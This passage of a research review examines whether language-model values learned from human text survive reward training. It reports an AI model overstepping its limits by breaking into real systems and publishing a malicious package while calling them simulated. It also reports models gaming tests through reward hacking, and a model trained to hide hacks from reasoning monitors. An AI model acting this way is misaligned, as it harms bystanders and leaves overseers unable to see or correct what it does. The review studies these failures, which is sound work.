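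The o3 results come from snapshots that OpenAI's customers never used, and safety training might have changed them a great deal. In two of the four main sets of coding tests, the increase was small, and for some pairings it was uncertain. The paper also describes inoculation prompting as only a partial remedy, citing later work in which models trained this way still generalized badly.

### Reckless work on real systems

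Some released models have gone much too far in pursuing a task, despite their safety training. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's machine. They had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected. The incidents covered seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours.

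In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public site most people use to install Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to get into a real security company's database. The model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation in its written reasoning.

Anthropic at first accepted this reasoning and reported that the model had been mistaken. Its researchers later reran the model from various points in the record, editing the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. When the researchers showed individual pieces of the same evidence to copies of the model without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognize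 a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning.

The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional company. It attacked much less often when the researchers added hints that nobody had authorized the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realized that its target was real, but that may have been luck, since it carried on in most reruns.

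The setup mistake can't explain every case. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

It is harder to tell whether the reward or the learned goal caused the behavior. These were tests, so nothing the models did earned a reward. The models were asked for the secret but not told which systems were off limits, much as the robot's owner never mentioned her vase. Breaking into a bystander's database to look for the secret fits a learned goal of finishing the task by almost any means. Anthropic searched its training for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. Such reasoning appeared in the reinforcement learning runs but didn't become more common during training,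 as it probably would have if the reward had directly favored it. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, is investigating the incidents separately.

### Penalties that teach a model to keep quiet

Penalizing a model for cheating can go wrong if the penalty affects what the model writes about its cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which training put pressure on the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

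If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to about 46. Someone monitoring the run by searching the reasoning for talk of hacking would have seen a large improvement while silent hacking roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed about the same, which is good evidence that training pressure on the reasoning made the model stop mentioning it. OpenAI's earlier experiment with penalizing a model's written reasoning had a similar outcome. In Google's run, the reward wrongly favored both cheating and not mentioning it. The figures don't show whether the model also learned a wrong goal, since everything it did was consistent with its reward.

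Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also fail without such a penalty. Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on records of its incidents. They caught the other models tested but missed Mythos 5, because its claims about a simulation led the monitor to classify the situation as one with nothing real at stake.

### How much developers catch and fix

This evidence can also be read more optimistically, because developers found most of these failures and often had a remedy. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent, and more varied safety training worked on the model that had learned sabotage. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that adding training environments designed to teach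 good behavior reduced biased reasoning on a test the model had not trained on. So environmental training can be part of the solution if people design some of the environments with their values in mind.

The misbehavior in the real incidents was also narrow. The models kept trying to solve the exercise, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid evidence of their actions. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. The models behaved differently from the agent Byrnes fears, which would hide its plans from people for months.

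Ordinary cheating has become less common in some tests as well. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, compares that model with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks that they could not complete honestly:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with an instruction not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
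| Impossible tasks on a computer screen | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| The same, with an instruction not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The trend isn't the same everywhere. Højmark and colleagues report that METR found a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking in training gets harder as models advance, and that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehavior as serious as Mythos 5's.

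Reward-seeking also makes a falling cheating rate harder to interpret. A drop from 45% to 37.5% could mean that a model is less willing to cheat. It could equally mean that the model is just as willing but recognizes one test in six as a test and behaves well on it. In Anthropic's simulated incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Their 30% rate might therefore overstate what they would do in a real system, or they might have been making the same excuse that Mythos 5 had made when its surroundings were real.

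The effect of the instructions is easier to interpret because each comparison involves one model and one kind of task. Asking Mythos Preview not to hack cut its hacking rate by nearly half on the coding problems and by more than two thirds on the computer tasks. But Opus 4.6 hacked more often on the computer tasks with a similar request than without it.

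## Whether a little human guidance on top of human text is enough

A one-line request not to cheat can change a model's behavior only if the model already has a concept of cheating. Language models learn this concept from human text, along with a great deal about what people want and resent. The best argument for sparse feedback is that if a model has already learned human values from text, people only have to pick out those values rather than teach them.

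The argument has five premises:

1. A model that predicts human writing well has learned what people value, and how people with different values behave.
2. It can therefore behave like many different kinds of people.
3. Picking out one kind of behavior takes much less information than teaching it from nothing.
4. The values that people pick out govern what the model does, as well as what it says about values.
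5. They still govern it after long training on environmental reward.

Some arithmetic supports premise 3. Suppose a household robot runs on a language model that can imitate a million characters, one of whom would treat the house as its owner wants. A million is roughly 2²⁰, so twenty error-free yes-or-no answers could identify that character if each question split the remaining candidates in half. If one answer in ten is wrong, the owner's twenty answers carry about 10.6 bits, still enough to pick one character out of about 1,500. The right character would already know what to do about the vase, the cables and thousands of other things she never mentioned.

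Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, summarize a theory along these lines called the persona selection model. A persona is whatever stays constant across one speaker's writing, such as traits, values and style. According to the theory, a model learns to simulate many personas from text, and later training combines parts of them into an assistant. Minder and colleagues worry that the resulting assistant may have values nobody intended, because this kind of guidance can only select from what the text contained.

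Premises 4 and 5 are harder to defend, because a model could learn exactly what humans value and still not act on it. A con artist, for example, knows what his victims value about as well as their friends do.

### A thousand examples and sixteen principles

In the 2023 paper *LIMA*, Chunting Zhou and colleagues took a model with 65 billion parameters that had only learned to predict text, and trained it on just 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers, with no reinforcement learning. Judges rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better 43% of the time. Adding 30 example conversations raised the share of excellent replies in longer dialogues from 45% to 76%. Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost everything from its first training on text and that later training mostly teaches it which style to answer in.

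Most of the thousand examples taught the model to be helpful, so LIMA is better evidence about style than about values. The model gave safe answers to only 80% of 30 sensitive test questions. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) point out in *Helpfulness Hurts* that if the hypothesis is right and later training only shifts a model's style of output, the next round of training can shift it again.

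Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces human judgments about harm with sixteen written principles. The model answers a harmful request, criticizes its answer against one principle, and rewrites it. It then trains on the rewritten answers. Next, a model picks which of two new answers better fits a principle. These choices train a reward model, much as human comparisons would.

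The model supplied all of the roughly 183,000 comparisons about harm this way. A page of principles can replace human comparisons only because the model already understands words like "harmful", which supports premise 1. But if the model misunderstands one of those words, the mistake enters the reward model unnoticed. People still supplied about 135,000 comparisons about helpfulness, so the method reduced the need for human feedback only on harm.

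Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) looked at guidance from a supervisor who often gets things wrong. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model, roughly at the level of GPT-2, and measured:

share of gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (score with correct labels − supervisor's score)

In weak-to-strong generalization, a student model trained on a weaker supervisor's faulty labels outperforms that supervisor. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 84%, and the student would have scored 90% with correct labels, it has recovered 80% of the gap. On language tasks, the best method tested recovered close to 80%. The likely explanation is that GPT-4, the student, could already do the tasks, and the faulty labels only had to show it which task to do.

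The method recovered far less when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. This is discouraging because that task was the most like learning someone's values.

### Writing values into the training text

Pretraining is a model's first and longest training stage, on an enormous body of text. Midtraining is a shorter stage at the end of pretraining, usually on more specialized documents. Researchers have begun adding documents about good behavior at both stages to give the model a better starting point for human guidance.

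*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four models that differed in their training text about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. For two of the models, about 1% of the text consisted of extra documents, written by language models, in which an AI faced a high-stakes decision. The researchers tested all four on scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option, such as whether to make a successor loyal to its developers or to the model's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option.

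| What the model had read | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good documents helped just as much in scenarios they had not covered, so the model had learned something more general than a list of answers. The second row complicates premise 1. Human text contains many stories about treacherous machines, and a model may learn from them that an AI would behave differently from a decent person.

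All four models then went through the same ordinary chat training, which included safety examples. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about good AIs chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary web text. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. The test questions were multiple-choice, though, and the models were too small to test as agents.

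Minder and colleagues found that the timing of guidance matters. They had a language model write short first-person comments on about a tenth of the training documents, applying a written constitution to each document's subject. Some models were trained on the comments from the beginning, and others were trained on the same comments only during midtraining, a later stage. Only the models that had the comments from the beginning made better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. They ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the rest put learning and creativity first. On risky choices, starting early gave an advantage of about 4 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 19 points in one with 3 billion parameters and five times as much training text. But late comments were enough to make a model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training.

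The two studies used different kinds of documents and different tests, which may explain why their findings about timing differ. In both, people wrote very little, and language models expanded it into millions of documents. That is promising for sparse feedback, but most of those models had already been trained on large amounts of human feedback.

### Giving reasons as well as examples

Good behavior in an example is usually compatible with several rules. If an example shows a model refusing to blackmail an engineer who is about to shut it down, the lesson could be to respect people's privacy, or just to be wary of emails about affairs. Explaining the behavior narrows down the possible lessons. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference explanations make by testing Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage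 research or frame a person for a crime to achieve a goal.

| Extra training | Tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples that also discuss values | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations advising users on their own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

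The advice conversations needed a twenty-eighth of the data, although they were much less similar to the test. Their quality depended mainly on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without this step, the rate of harmful choices was 19%. Anthropic now explains the reasons for its intentions throughout the constitution, because it expects this to make Claude more likely to adopt good values.

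In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, which cut its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. They noticed that models trained this way gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe. These models had learned about a character without fully taking on the role, which is the gap between premise 1 and premise 4.

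Explanations worked less well in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026). The models assigned ships' crews to trading runs in an invented world, under a charter with seven rules. Midtraining documents covered all seven, but the examples in later training used only five. The models followed those five perfectly. The largest, with 110 billion parameters, followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read about the charter. The benefit shrank when the documents described those two rules without showing anyone following them.

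This test is harder than the argument from human text requires, because nothing in human writing would lead a model to expect the charter's rules. They concern matters such as which crew has had fewer runs this year, whereas thousands of years of human writing support a rule against blackmail.

### How little data the newest methods use

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that would reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and made-up facts. Each method got about half an hour of training on a single GPU. The best methods reduced all ten failures on tests the agents had never seen, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

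They also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, though the comparison was lopsided because each person's idea got one attempt while the agents tried roughly 150 methods. The improvement was also partial. On sycophancy, for example, two comparison runs closed 23% and 29% of the gap to a perfect score.

The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and 74% of their methods used the small model's own outputs. The small model could therefore already produce the better behavior, and training made it more common, which supports premise 3. Larger training sets did not improve the scores.

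In another test, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples raised that version's alignment score to 65%, close to the 72% of the released model, which had received all of Anthropic's alignment training. Published methods for open models have used hundreds of thousands of human or machine comparisons.

The early version had already had some training on alignment-related data before the 2,400 examples. The agent was also optimizing the same automated audit that produced the score. People still had to decide which ten failures mattered and build tests for them. The robot's owner has no such benchmark for her vase, so an automated researcher would have no score to improve.

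In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI added guidance during reinforcement learning instead of before it. They kept the training mostly standard but mixed in a small fraction of conversations that rewarded the model for traits such as honesty and openness to correction. On 44 of 53 tests, including tests of deception and reward hacking, this model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training. When the added conversations were all about health, the model still improved on tests unrelated to health.

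### How little it takes to undo the guidance

If a few examples can select good behavior, a few may also be able to select bad behavior. Seawell and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Xiangyu Qi and others that ten examples written to compromise a model's safety training could do so. Even training on harmless everyday datasets weakened it. Training on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make a model misbehave much more widely. Tice and colleagues found that training on their documents about good AIs did not prevent this.

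Baines and colleagues measured the effect in their invented world. They gave a model 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the crew that the charter favored was also the cheapest. When the charter later favored a crew that wasn't the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. They then repeated the training with 164 of the examples changed so that the model chose the cheapest crew against the charter. After that, it followed the charter 13% of the time.

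The 164 examples were only 2% of the total, but they were the only ones that distinguished the two motives, and they all favored the same one. Similarly, in CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to mostly stop the agent from running past it. A small share of examples can determine whether a learner pursues the intended goal or a different one if the remaining examples are consistent with both. So a developer with little human feedback should use it on cases where the reward and the intended values disagree. But environmental reward will also produce such cases, and in those it will reinforce the wrong behavior.

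The changed model retained its knowledge of the charter. In conversation, it discussed and endorsed the rules about as often as the model that followed them. Another model, trained by reinforcement learning with written reasoning, often used ideas from the charter to narrow its options, sometimes quoting the charter word for word, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. Premise 1 held in these experiments but premise 4 failed, and an interview with the model would not have revealed that failure.

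Jagadeesh and colleagues report a more hopeful result. They trained two models to give inaccurate medical advice, after first training one of them in beneficial traits. That model's behavior outside medicine worsened much less than the other's. But the other model had been through no reinforcement learning of any kind, so the protection may have come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the traits the first model was taught.

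### Values before and after training on reward

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* comes closest to testing premise 5. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about AIs behaving well, another on the same number about AIs behaving badly, and the third on neither. All three then received reasoning training, including reinforcement learning on automatically checked mathematics and coding problems, but no safety training.

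On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the three versions still ranked in the expected order afterwards. In realistic chat tests, the two versions trained on documents scored about the same, and at least as well as the third. When the models worked as agents, the averages for all three were indistinguishable, so little of what the documents taught carried over to the situations that matter most for an agent.

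Yet scores rose during reinforcement learning on every chat test except the one for blackmail. This fits *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025), which argues that verifiable rewards can improve reasoning without weakening safety. But *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists side effects, such as models becoming less likely to answer "I don't know."

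Rising scores don't show that a model's motives are intact. The snapshots of o3 that increasingly followed their grader's preferences also came from training for ability alone, and such a model would do well on any test where good behavior seemed to be what the grader wanted. The choice of tasks also matters, because some reward bad behavior more than others. Mathematics problems seldom reward breaking a promise. But when Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained a small model on tasks where breaking a stated rule earned more, the model began breaking rules even on tasks where it hadn't before.

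The subject of later training can also affect whether a model keeps a value it has learned. Seawell and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter model that had learned compassion for animals from 3,000 documents, and trained it further on 5,000 examples. On English questions, its compassion score fell from 60% to 36% after training on general helpfulness, but was 65% after training on coding. They suggest that skills from unrelated subjects interfere less with each other.

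They recommend coding data for this reason, but their reinforcement learning results are less reassuring. On questions in many languages, the score was 15% after reinforcement learning on helpfulness and 30% after reinforcement learning on coding. The original model scored about 44% when its English and non-English results are combined, so coding seems to have eroded its values too. Reward models scored the answers in both cases, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened with unit tests.

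Safety training can protect a model from learning harmful behavior by making its harmful answers rare. Reinforcement learning strengthens only what a model tries, so a model that almost never gives harmful answers leaves almost nothing harmful to reward. This protection has little to do with how deeply the model holds its values. To examine it, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, rewarded 11 safety-trained models for satisfying simulated users, half of whom preferred bad advice. Larger models did less harm as life coaches, but they exploited the susceptible half more when they acted as general assistants or answered political questions. Most standard safety tests did not predict which models would become harmful.

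This protection probably weakens as training gets longer. Each model in that study wrote about 3,000 answers during training. If a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts on average, there is about a 74% chance that the answer never appears in 3,000 attempts. In a million attempts, it would appear about a hundred times.

None of these experiments trains a capable model with full safety training for a long time on environmental reward alone and compares its behavior as an agent before and after. Tice and colleagues did no reinforcement learning, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements would survive it. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but their tasks rewarded harmless behavior, which we would expect to preserve those benefits. Premise 5 therefore has some support for short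 training on well-checked tasks and very little for agents that learn mostly by acting.

### Agents that did not start from text

All of this evidence comes from models that first learned to produce human writing. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes argues that the advantage would disappear in an agent trained from scratch by experience. He accepts, with some caveats, that a chat model seeming kind is real evidence that it is kind, because it inherits its tendencies from people and most people value kindness for its own sake. If an agent trained by experience seemed equally kind, he would assume it was cooperating only while cooperation benefited it.

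His reason is that predicting text directly trains a model to behave like the people it observes, whereas a robot doesn't learn to behave like people just by watching them. People imitate each other only when they want to. For example, someone is more likely to take up skateboarding if a person they admire does it, and less likely if a person they despise does. He also rejects the hope that good habits will spread by themselves, because an agent that learns to cooperate in the 95% of situations where this serves its interests has no reason to cooperate in the other 5%.

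If he is right, letting such an agent read human text afterwards would not solve the problem. It could learn from novels exactly how its owner would feel about the vase and use that knowledge only to predict her reactions. The text has to train what the agent itself produces.

The opposing view is that future agents will keep a base of human text, so the question will seldom arise. Developers have practical reasons to keep it, since an agent that understands language can follow an instruction the first time it gets one and doesn't have to rediscover what people have already written down. Even systems known for learning by themselves began with human work, AlphaProof with proofs and the models in *Absolute Zero* with text. If documents about good behavior do improve a model, developers also have a safety reason to keep the human text.

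These are good reasons to expect text-based agents for now, but developers could still build other kinds. Ineffable Intelligence plans a system that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, and Byrnes expects a more powerful kind of learning algorithm to eventually replace language models.

Many agents may fall in between, with a base of text and a growing amount of reinforcement learning on top. Byrnes thinks that language models still get most of their ability from text, and that the small but growing part they get from reward has brought a similarly small but growing amount of callous behavior. For these agents, the disagreement about scope is about how long values from text last. A household robot built on a language model would know on its first day that people don't want their vases broken. Whether it still avoided vases after a million steps of reinforcement learning would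 depend largely on how often breaking something had earned it more reward.
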